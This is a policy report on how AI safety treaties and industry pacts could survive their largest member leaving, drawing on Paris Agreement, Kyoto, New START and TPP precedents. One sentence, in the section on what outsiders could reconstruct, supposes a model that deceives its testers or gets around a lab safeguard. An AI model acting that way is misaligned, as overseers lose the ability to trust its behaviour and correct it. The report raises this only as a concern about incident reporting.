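# Designing AI safety agreements that survive the withdrawal of their largest member

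## What it means for the largest member to leave an agreement

An AI safety agreement is a set of promises, between governments or between companies, about how they will develop and release artificial intelligence. Most proposals aim at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the few developers able to build them. An agreement might cap training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, or it might let inspectors into data centres. Either way, it needs the cooperation of the few parties that have the data centres. According to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's collection of research on where AI chips go, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

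Suppose every country signed a treaty on AI computing and the United States later left. The treaty would lose only one of its nearly two hundred members, but roughly 70% of the hardware it covered. How useful the treaty would still be depends partly on how the United States left.

### Ways of leaving

Withdrawal is a party's lawful, one-sided ending of its own obligations under an agreement that continues for the others. It usually takes effect after a notice period, which begins when the party announces its exit. President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the government declared the exit complete a year later. During that year it stopped funding the organisation and withdrew all its staff, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The United States was therefore absent in practice while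 it was still legally a full member.

A state can also repudiate an agreement, which means declaring that it is no longer bound when it has no lawful way to leave. North Korea did roughly this in 1997, when it announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant has no exit clause, and the United Nations refused to accept the announcement, as Helfer recounts in *Terminating Treaties* (2012).

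Suspension is less clear-cut, because the party says it is still in the agreement. New START, signed in 2010, capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but promised to keep to the caps. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data and blocked Russian inspectors, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. A reluctant member can also let an agreement expire, which requires no action. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the caps informally.

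Some large states never fully join an agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has an entry-into-force threshold, meaning that it binds no one until a set of named states has ratified it. The United States, one of those states, has signed but not ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force.

The last route is obstruction from within, in which a country remains a member but blocks the decisions, appointments or money an institution needs. In a mild case, the United States did not pay its $130.3 million in WHO dues for 2024, when it was a full member and had announced no exit, according to *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026). An obstructing member keeps its vote and its seat, so the others cannot easily plan to work without it, as they could after a withdrawal.

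### What the law does by default

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the background rules. Many of its rules on exit apply only where the parties have not written their own.

Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer explains that an exit that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the state remains a party, possibly one in breach. The conditions are seldom demanding. A typical clause requires six or twelve months' notice and no reasons. Arms control treaties often do require reasons, but they generally let the departing state judge them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either side to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2002, one of several such exits listed in *New START Expiry*, from the British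 defence institute RUSI. Article 54 therefore does not stop a state from leaving, but it does give the other parties a date for the departure.

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text says so. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, lapses if it drops below six parties. Helfer cites the legal commentator Mark Villiger for an exception: if a treaty required one particular state to join before it could start, and that state later withdraws, one can assume the treaty terminates. The Vienna Convention does not spell out this exception, but it could cause problems for an AI treaty. Negotiators would be tempted to make American and Chinese ratification a condition of entry into force, since neither country wants to restrain itself alone. That condition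 might later let either country end the treaty for everybody by leaving. A clause stating that the treaty continues without them would remove the doubt.

Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that is silent about exit unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that may leave must give at least twelve months' notice. This wording was a compromise. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission, proposed listing which treaties states could leave and which would continue indefinitely. The first list included treaties of military, technical or scientific cooperation and the founding charters of international organisations, and the second included disarmament treaties. The drafters disagreed about the lists and dropped them. An AI agreement could have belonged on both, as scientific cooperation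 where it pools test results and as disarmament where it caps training compute. Drafters who omit an exit clause to make the agreement look permanent are therefore taking a risk on how others will later classify it.

They also cannot be sure that the classification will matter. It seems to have mattered in the North Korean case. The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned that other human rights treaties of the period had exit clauses, so the omission was deliberate, and in 2000 North Korea filed an overdue report as if it had never left. The United States gave the rule less weight in March 2005, when it left the protocol under which the International Court of Justice heard disputes over consular rights. The Congressional Research Service dates that exit to the year after the court ruled against the country. Helfer lists it among the exits made without the year's notice that Article 56 requires.

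The WHO shows the limits of the rule most clearly. Its founders deliberately left out an exit clause, but the Soviet Union and its allies announced their departure in 1949 and 1950. All were back by 1956 after paying a symbolic fee. Bosi's *Can the US Leave the WHO* notes that the organisation has tended to treat such states as inactive members. When Argentina gave notice in 2025, the WHO's assembly eventually took note of the letter and decided that no further action was desirable, according to the organisation's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. The United States differs because in 1948 Congress reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations for the organisation's current year. It owed $260.6 million when its notice ran out. The US government says it has left, but the WHO describes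 the notification as still pending before its governing bodies.

The WHO lost US funding whether or not the withdrawal was legally valid. It cut its planned 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and still had a gap of about $1.7 billion to fill, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. Even if Article 56 keeps a state legally a member, it cannot make that state pay or take part.

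Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a change might qualify if it gives a country outside the agreement a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That seems plausible as a motive for leaving but weaker as a legal plea, since negotiators of an AI treaty would almost certainly have discussed the possibility and therefore foreseen it. Smaller members who wanted to leave because the largest had gone would face the same difficulty. They could say that its participation was the whole basis of their consent, but the exit clause it used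 would be evidence that they knew it might leave.

Under Article 70, a state has no further duty to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, so inspections and reports stop. Rights and obligations that the treaty had already created, such as unpaid debts, still stand, and the state remains responsible for earlier breaches. Under Article 43, it must also still meet any obligation that general international law imposes independently of the treaty.

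Parties can instead write a survival clause, which keeps some obligations binding for a time after exit. Many investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for a further ten to twenty years. Parties can also add duties to the notice period, when all existing duties still apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters under supervision during its twelve-month notice period. A state that had decided to race might not comply. Finke points out that the fastest build-out of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a year's notice leaves time to build one as well as to dismantle one.

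### Declarations and company policies

None of these articles applies to a political declaration. In June 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission provisionally defined a non-binding international agreement as a written one that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Fife explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026) that the words "as such" leave room for some legal effects. A country's domestic law may give the text force, and the text may help to interpret a treaty. But a government that has only signed a declaration needs no exit clause and owes no notice. It can stop complying without saying so, which makes its departure hard to date.

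The committee deliberately left private entities out of its definition, so even that definition doesn't cover a company's safety policy. A company can usually change its policy by publishing a new version. The only constraints are any domestic laws or contracts that apply to the promise, and the reaction of customers, staff and rivals.

An unratified promise can outlast a treaty, which gives weak legal form one advantage. Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia was still respecting the treaty's caps, though "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

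### What one would want to keep

An agreement can still exist and have a secretariat after it has stopped doing anything. Three of its functions are worth tracking separately because they can fail at different times.

Parties use verification to check that others keep to the agreement. Its survival is fairly easy to observe by counting inspections and seeing whether inspectors can still enter the places that matter. Under New START, the two sides made eighteen visits a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that they then halted visits by mutual agreement because of COVID-19, and that Russia rebuffed American attempts to restart them in late 2022. On-site verification had therefore stopped well before the 2023 suspension, for a reason unrelated to either side wanting to leave.

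Information sharing is the flow of facts that members would not otherwise have, whether or not anybody uses them to check compliance. For AI, these could include warnings about an incident or methods for testing a model. Signs that sharing continues include whether reports still arrive on time and who sends them. Whether scheduled meetings take place is a rougher sign; New START's joint commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Information can keep flowing after a member has decided to leave, if that member needs it. American government scientists took part in the WHO's 2025 consultation on the seasonal flu vaccine midway through the notice year, and Fletcher reports that a senior official said such limited engagement might continue.

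Norms are shared expectations about how to behave, and they are the hardest of the three to observe. Russia's continued respect for the New START caps may reflect a surviving norm, or Russia may have no present use for more deployed warheads. Better evidence would come from a case where a state would have benefited from breaking the norm but held back, or where it broke the norm and felt obliged to make excuses. Others must also be able to observe the state's conduct. Now that inspections and data exchanges have ended, each side has to rely mostly on its own satellites and intelligence to know whether the other is within the caps, so a norm that outlives verification depends partly on trust.

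A further question for each function is whether it still applies to the member that left or only to those that remain. Inspections could work perfectly in every other country and still miss most of the world's AI chips.

### What "largest" can mean

An agreement's largest member is the party with the biggest share of whatever the agreement depends on, which is not necessarily the regulated activity. The WHO lost its biggest donor. Losing a poor country with many disease outbreaks would have left a gap in its disease surveillance instead of its budget.

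The United States is plainly the largest country in AI by activity, but the largest company is harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI comes first with about 1.74 million and Google DeepMind second with 1.58 million, but the plausible range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million, so DeepMind may be first. OpenAI's share of the five-company total is about 28%. No single company's exit would affect an industry pact as much as an American exit would affect a treaty. Ranking companies by the hardware they own gives a different order. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, while five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according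 to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If an agreement relied on reports from data-centre owners, its remaining members could still learn much of what a well-known AI developer was running after that developer left.

A party can also be large because of the data it provides. OpenAI is the only one of the five developers that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, in units of electrical power. If it stopped doing so, outsiders would lose their most reliable figure for the whole industry, regardless of what happened to the chips.

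An agreement enforced by restricting access to advanced AI chips would also depend on the United States, which controls their export. If the United States left, little of that penalty would remain. American export policy can also change quickly. In January 2026, a US rule opened the way to case-by-case licences for sales to China, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. Some chips get through even when Washington applies the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025.

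### Two meanings of "self-executing"

One way to prepare for a member's departure is to decide the consequences in advance. In a self-executing commitment, a stated trigger brings about the consequence without a new political decision. In May 2026 the WHO's members agreed that the United States will lose its vote in their assembly from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues is still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The members had to pass a resolution to set this condition, but the outcome now depends on whether the United States pays. Health Policy Watch also reports that Iran and Grenada had faced the same penalty and avoided it by paying enough. Losing a vote matters little to a country that says it has already left, however, and automatic consequences are only as strong as the departing member's interest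 in avoiding them.

American lawyers use "self-executing" differently, to describe a treaty that U.S. courts can apply as domestic law without further legislation. This distinction was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had held that the United States failed to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reconsidered. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas declined, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that a treaty becomes binding domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and is ratified on that basis. The Court read the UN Charter's promise to comply with the international court as a commitment to future action by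 the political branches.

That obligation was not self-executing between governments either. The Charter's remedy for ignoring a judgment is a referral to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. An obligation can also be self-executing in one sense but not the other. Suppose an AI treaty obliged members to stop selling chips to any state that shut out inspectors. The trigger would be automatic between governments, but an American court might still refuse to enforce it until Congress had legislated.

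## The Paris Agreement after the United States left twice

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the main treaty on limiting climate change. It was adopted under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose secretariat organises the annual climate summits and collects national reports. The United States has left the agreement twice. It was the largest member financially and in historical emissions, although China emits more greenhouse gas each year.

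### How the agreement works

Each government sets its own emissions target and submits a new one every five years. It must pursue domestic policies aimed at meeting the target, but missing the target does not break the treaty. The reporting rules are stricter, because Article 13 obliges every party to report its emissions using common methods. Technical experts then review the report and other governments discuss the country's progress, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. The least developed countries and small island states may decide how much of this information to submit.

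Negotiators set the entry-into-force threshold at 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's emissions. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before American voters first elected Donald Trump. Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal only once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect at least a year after the notice.

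### Two exits and a harder return

Trump announced the first exit in June 2017 but could not give notice until November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, more than three years after the announcement and one day after Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the United States returned on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

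The second exit was faster because the three-year lock-in, which restarted when the country rejoined, had run out in February 2024. Trump gave notice on 27 January 2025, a week into the new term, and the exit took effect a year later, according to the UN's formal notification, *United States of America* (2025). Article 28 therefore kept the United States in the agreement for almost all of Trump's first term but for only a year of the second.

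In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would also leave the Paris Agreement's parent convention, a step no other state has announced. United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records the notice on 27 February 2026 and gives the exit date as 27 February 2027. As of December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported in mid-November that the withdrawal from the convention was still pending.

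Leaving the convention matters mainly because only its parties can join the Paris Agreement. In 2021 the United States needed thirty days to return to Paris. After February 2027 it would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes ninety days, and then wait another thirty for Paris. Rejoining the convention might also require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, since the Senate voted on it in 1992. President Obama joined Paris without a Senate vote, on the grounds that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States that called for Senate approval.

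Lawyers disagree about whether that vote still counts. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate action* cites Jean Galbraith, a law professor who argues that the Senate's consent remains valid and would let a future president rejoin alone. Sue Biniaz, one of the main legal architects of the Paris Agreement, finds this persuasive. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School points out that no court has tested the argument, and Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the country has no way back. Even if Galbraith is right, other governments can't be sure of it when deciding how much to rely on an American return.

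### Whether other countries followed

No other country has left the Paris Agreement, which still has 194 parties. The summits have also continued. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, counted 197 nations due to take part in the November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, the second in a row without a US delegation.

It is harder to say whether the exit made other governments choose weaker targets. A proper estimate would compare the targets they set with those they would have set had the United States stayed. The second notice came during tariff disputes and in the same year that new targets were due, so simply comparing targets before and after it can't isolate its effect.

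Carbon Brief collected expert opinions, not estimates of this kind. Depledge expects the cooperation to hold and says the same exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the talks may go better without the Trump administration's negotiators, though a long absence could give reluctant countries an excuse to do little. Biniaz is more worried about the negotiations, because American diplomats often brokered compromises between other parties.

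The Antalya summit gives Biniaz's concern some support, because its main political text collapsed in the final hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for insisting on wording that many developing countries would not accept. Its publisher, the Third World Network, is an advocacy group that often sides with those countries. On either account, the governments that blocked the text wanted it to be stronger, so they were not following the United States towards weaker commitments. A skilled broker might have rescued the text, but one failed summit can't show that the United States would have been that broker. The parties still adopted decisions on many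 other items, and around 80 countries signed a separate pledge on electrification.

The United States can also influence climate policy from outside the Paris Agreement. In 2025 it threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that backed a plan to cut shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization. The members delayed the plan. The United States still belongs to that organization and has not said it will leave, so the threats were closer to obstruction from within than to withdrawal. They may have done more immediate damage than either exit from Paris.

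### Who counts American emissions now

Industrialised countries must send the secretariat a greenhouse gas inventory by 15 April each year. The United States filed none in 2025 or 2026. It was a party to both the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention at the first deadline and is still bound by the convention, so it broke a legal duty both times.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed the 2025 emissions inventory but did not release it. The Environmental Defense Fund obtained it through a freedom of information request and put it online. The agency seemed not to have started the 2026 inventory, according to *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026). Researchers at the University of Maryland built a substitute from the methods and data behind earlier official inventories and published it on the day of the deadline. They estimated American emissions in 2024 at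 about 5.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 0.2% more than the year before.

American states needed the federal figures too. Maine's environment commissioner told the state's climate council that the university and a coalition of states had helped replace the missing data, as Bangor Daily News (2026) reported in June. Maine's emissions report was delayed, but the commissioner expected to publish it before its December 2026 deadline.

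The substitute is useful, but it has not replaced the official inventory in the treaty system. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026), published more than four months after the Maryland report, leaves the American rows blank. It reports that industrialised countries' emissions have fallen 31% since 1990, or 38.9% with forests and land use included, but both figures omit the United States. Adding the Maryland figures would make the fall roughly 8 to 11 percentage points smaller, so anyone who reads only the headline number will think industrialised countries have cut emissions by considerably more than they have.

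The substitute also depends on data that the federal government still collects. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO told Carbon Brief that outsiders can get close to the official figures for carbon dioxide as long as the US Energy Information Administration keeps publishing detailed energy statistics, which is not guaranteed. Emissions from farming and land use, and gases other than carbon dioxide, are far harder to estimate. The official inventory has also used reports that companies must file with the EPA. E&E News' *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for reporting GHG emissions* traces this requirement to a 2008 instruction from Congress, so it rests on domestic law and does not depend on treaty membership.

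Some monitoring depends less on official cooperation. Climate TRACE's *Independent Greenhouse gas Emissions Tracking* publishes monthly estimates by country and sector, based on about 2.8 million emission sources. Other governments can use these estimates to learn roughly what the United States emits, but not to make American officials answer a reviewer's questions about the numbers.

Scientific cooperation has survived in a similar way. The US government stopped attending meetings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, and nominated no authors for its next reports. Universities and other institutions put forward American scientists instead, and 55 authors with US affiliations are working on the reports. Philanthropies have helped pay for their travel. But member governments approve the final wording, and the US government will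 have no say in it.

### Who pays

The United States normally provides about 22% of the UN climate secretariat's core budget. It paid €7.2 million for 2024 and cleared €3.4 million of older debts, according to The Star's *Bloomberg philanthropy to cover U.S. climate dues after Paris withdrawal* (2025), but then stopped paying. In June 2025 the parties raised the core budget by 10%, to €81.5 million over two years. ThePrint reports that they increased China's share from 15% to 20% but still assigned 22% to the United States, which had already said it would not pay.

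In mid-May 2026 the United States owed €15.4 million and China owed €9.7 million, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026). In total, 148 parties had not paid in full for the year. The American exit therefore widened a funding gap that late payment by other members would have left anyway.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, promised in January 2025 that Bloomberg Philanthropies would cover both the American dues and the country's emissions reporting. The foundation had already committed about $15 million after the first announced exit, according to The Hill, and it gave another $12.05 million in the first months of 2026. According to UNFCCC (2026), the secretariat then used €6.9 million from a private donor for work that the core budget would otherwise have funded, partly because it expected to lose a party's contributions. The document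 does not name the donor, but Bloomberg Philanthropies is the most likely donor, since no other private body gave that much in the first eight months of 2026. The €6.9 million is about four-fifths of what the United States owed for the year.

Even with this help, the core budget for 2026 was only 67% funded by the end of June. UNFCCC (2026) reports that the 2024–25 budget was fully funded once the secretariat counted interest and unspent balances from earlier years. Such funds can carry an institution through the first year or two after a member leaves, so its early accounts may make it seem safer than it is.

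Private money has covered the cheapest part of the American contribution. The Trump administration also cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries. Those pledges were worth more than 300 times Bloomberg's 2026 gift, and no foundation has offered to replace them.

### Kyoto and the power of the last country to join

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an earlier agreement under the same convention, set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries only. The Clinton administration signed it, but the Senate opposed it and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, so the United States never joined and had no need to withdraw.

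The absence of the United States nearly prevented the Kyoto Protocol from taking effect. Like the Paris Agreement, Kyoto needed 55 parties, and they had to include industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%. Without the United States, the remaining countries could reach at most 64%, and without Russia as well, only 47%. The protocol therefore could not take effect unless Russia joined.

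Russia made use of this position. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin linked that concession to faster progress on Kyoto. Russia ratified in November and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia had to do little to meet the limits. It had promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and inventory data show that by 2010 they were 37% below it, mainly because its economy collapsed after the Soviet Union ended. It also stood to gain unused allowances it could sell.

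No single country could block the Paris Agreement from taking effect, because its threshold counted emissions from the whole world. In the official table, China's share was about 20% and the American share about 18%. Even if both had stayed out, the remaining countries, with 62% of emissions, could have met the threshold, although almost all of them would have had to join. Drafters should therefore check a threshold against the largest member's share, then check whether any other country would become indispensable if that member refused to join.

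Binding limits can give a country a reason to leave a treaty that is already in force, as Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol shows. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to an average of 6% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012, but in 2010 they were 20% above that level. It gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, which spared it from buying allowances to make up the difference.

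### Whether Paris survived because its parties promised so little

Canada's exit gives this explanation some support. A government about to miss a binding target has a reason to leave, but one about to miss its Paris target can stay anyway. The fact that 194 parties remain is therefore weak evidence that the agreement constrains them. But two treaties are too few to settle the matter. Clean energy had become much cheaper by the time of the American exits, and Depledge suggests that this changed what the other countries had to gain from staying.

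Defenders of the agreement can reply that reporting and review are real obligations, and the 2026 inventories support them. By early August, 42 of the 43 industrialised parties had filed, nearly all of them by the April deadline, which was the first after the second American exit. Russia filed in June, and only the United States did not file. Preparing an inventory takes specialist staff and a great deal of data, and it exposes a government to criticism, so near-complete compliance suggests that governments take the obligation seriously. However, these were mostly wealthy countries with decades of practice, and they would have owed inventories under the convention even without the Paris Agreement.

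The Paris Agreement does little when a member refuses to report. The United States missed two inventories, and the only consequence was some blank rows in a table. The members that stayed have kept reporting, but the review of their reports was short of money even before the United States, the largest funder, left. The secretariat's project for technical reviews of national reports received 31% of its planned voluntary funding in 2024–25, a period that includes the last year in which the United States paid its core dues. By June 2026, the equivalent project for 2026–27 had received 37%.

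### What outsiders could reconstruct about AI

If a leading AI state stopped reporting, outsiders could probably still estimate how much hardware it had from chip sales, company accounts, electricity connections and satellite images of data centres, much as they use energy statistics to estimate carbon dioxide emissions. The estimates would be rough. The top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's computing power is two and a half times the bottom, even though the company's parent still publishes accounts.

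The training compute of a particular model is harder to estimate from outside. It is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the run's duration. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days at 40% efficiency. An outsider might know the number of chips but not how many were serving customers or training something else. If only a fifth worked on the model, the true figure would be 7 × 10^25. Outside estimates of this kind therefore give an upper limit, which could show that a developer had too few chips to break a cap on training compute, but not that a developer with enough chips had broken it.

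Incidents are the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. They could piece together a failure that harmed customers or reached another company's systems, since the victims would have their own records. But a model that deceived its testers or got around a safeguard inside a laboratory might leave no trace elsewhere. Staff could leak the incident, or a records request could uncover it if the developer had been required to report it to its government. The two missing American inventories suggest how important that requirement is. The Environmental Defense Fund could publish the 2025 inventory because officials had already written it, and for 2026 the university could start from decades of public data and methods. Nobody has a comparable archive of AI incidents. Members that want such records to outlast a withdrawal would need each state to require them under domestic law from the start, and even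 then a later government could stop collecting them.

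## From the Trans-Pacific Partnership to an eleven-country agreement

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, had not taken effect when the United States withdrew, and it never did. The other eleven countries put most of its text into a new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which has been in force since December 2018.

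The United States was the TPP's lead architect, and the text closely resembled earlier US trade agreements (Schott, 2018, *The TPP*). Members would have removed almost all tariffs on each other's goods and followed common rules on matters such as investment, patents and state-owned companies. All twelve signed in February 2016, but the US Congress never voted on the agreement. On 23 January 2017, President Trump ordered officials to withdraw the American signature and stated a preference for dealing with countries one at a time (Trump, 2017, *Withdrawal of the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership Negotiations and Agreement*).

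A week later the US government wrote to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's official records. According to *Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement*, a record by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), the letter stated that the United States would not become a party and that its signature had created no legal obligations. The TPP had a six-month notice period for withdrawal and a clause keeping it in force for the remaining parties. But both applied only to parties, and no country could be a party until the treaty took effect, so the United States could leave immediately.

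### Why the TPP could not start without the United States

Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* gives two ways for the agreement to enter into force. All twelve signatories could ratify it within two years. Failing that, at least six had to ratify it, together accounting for at least 85% of the twelve countries' combined GDP in 2013.

Under any rule of this kind, a country can block the treaty alone if its share is larger than 100% minus the threshold, which at 85% means more than 15%. The table applies this test to the 2016 GDP figures that Schott gives. The treaty used 2013 figures, but the difference is too small to change which countries could block it.

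| Signatory | Share of combined GDP | Most the others could reach without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| Japan | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| Canada | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| Australia | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| Mexico | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| The other seven combined | 5.0% | 95.0% |

The eleven countries other than the United States had a combined GDP of about $10.2 trillion, but bringing the treaty into force required $24.4 trillion. New Zealand ratified the treaty in May 2017, after the American exit, but further ratifications could not close that gap. Japan's GDP was also large enough, though only just, to block the treaty. The seven smallest economies together had too little GDP to block it that way, but if all seven had stayed out, only five countries would have remained, one short of the required six.

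The negotiators knew that the treaty could not enter into force without both Japan and the United States. Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported this requirement and attributed the rule to Japan. Japan probably wanted to avoid opening its protected farm markets without gaining better access to the American market. The rule protected the other signatories from being bound without the United States, but it also let the United States block the treaty for all of them. The TPP made both countries indispensable from the start, whereas Russia became indispensable to the Kyoto Protocol only after the United States refused to join.

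### Counting countries instead of GDP

Schott, in *The CPTPP*, credits Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore with saving the agreement. In May 2017 ministers from all eleven countries met in Hanoi and asked officials to find a way to bring it into force. According to Scoop's *TPP11 demonstrate unity in Vietnam* (2017), they also wanted to make it easy for the original signatories to become members. In practice, this meant leaving room for the United States to return. The eleven countries settled the main terms that November and signed in March 2018.

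The new treaty has seven articles and an annex. Its first article incorporates the TPP's text by reference, except for four of the final clauses, one of which contained the 85% rule. DFAT's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, the text published by Australia's foreign ministry, replaces that rule with one under which the treaty takes effect sixty days after six signatories, or half of them, whichever is smaller, have ratified it. With eleven signatories, both thresholds are six. If three more countries had dropped out before signing, four ratifications would have been enough.

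Applying the old 85% GDP threshold to the eleven remaining countries would have let either Japan or Canada veto the agreement, because Japan had about 49% of the group's GDP and Canada just over 15%.

The first six countries to ratify were Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Singapore, which together had about 32% of the original group's GDP. The eleven-country agreement entered into force on 30 December 2018, according to CSIS's *TPP Moves On Without the United States*. This was just under two years after the United States withdrew.

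### Suspending provisions instead of deleting them

The eleven also had to decide what to do with terms they had accepted mainly to satisfy the United States. They suspended 22 items, by New Zealand's count, and left the rest of the TPP almost unchanged.

Roughly half of the suspended items concerned intellectual property, including longer copyright terms, patent extensions to make up for administrative delays, and exclusive rights over the test data for new medicines. Other suspended items would have let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration over certain contracts and permits. Two items only adjusted dates in the commitments of Brunei and Malaysia, so not every item was an American demand.

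Governments that buy medicines were among the clearest winners. New Zealand's drug-buying agency, Pharmac, avoided procedural changes that would mainly have helped the pharmaceutical industry. MFAT had expected those changes to cost NZ$4.5 million at first and NZ$2.2 million a year afterwards. Governments also faced fewer possible claims from investors. The losers were the companies, many of them American, that would have held the longer patents and copyrights.

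The suspended terms are still part of the treaty but have no legal effect, according to DFAT's *CPTPP suspensions explained*. Members can revive them only by consensus, and a revived term binds a country only after that country has completed its own legal procedures. Because the terms were suspended, the eleven didn't have to renegotiate the text. If they had deleted an American demand, a country might have asked to take back whatever it had conceded in exchange. Suspension was also meant to make it easier for the United States to return. Asian Trade Centre's *CPTPP suspensions* describes the removal of the terms as temporary.

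The United States has not returned. President Biden offered Asian countries a looser economic framework, but its negotiators failed to agree on market access, which Schott calls the core of a trade agreement. Offering to restore the suspended terms, such as stronger drug patents, was unlikely to bring the United States back, because it had already won those terms in the original text and left anyway. It left because its new president preferred bilateral deals and both main parties had turned against agreements of this kind.

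If the United States changed its mind, it would have to apply like any other country, and any member could refuse to revive a suspended term it disliked. The United Kingdom, which joined later, now has the same veto. Suspension therefore saved the treaty quickly but gave the United States little reason to rejoin.

### What the eleven still gained

An economic model by Peter Petri and colleagues, whose results Schott reports, predicted that the full TPP would eventually raise the eleven countries' combined income by $334 billion, or 2.2%. Without the United States, the predicted gain was $158 billion, or 1.0%, a little under half as much. The United States would lose $2 billion instead of gaining $131 billion.

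The remaining gains came from tariffs that the eleven cut for each other. New Zealand had no free trade agreement with Japan, Canada, Mexico or Peru, so it gained better access to all four markets. Japan's tariff on New Zealand beef would fall from 38.5% to 9% over sixteen years. Japan already charged a lower rate on Australian beef under a separate agreement. Six of the eleven, including Australia, Canada and Mexico, already had trade agreements with the United States, so they had less to lose from its exit than countries such as Vietnam.

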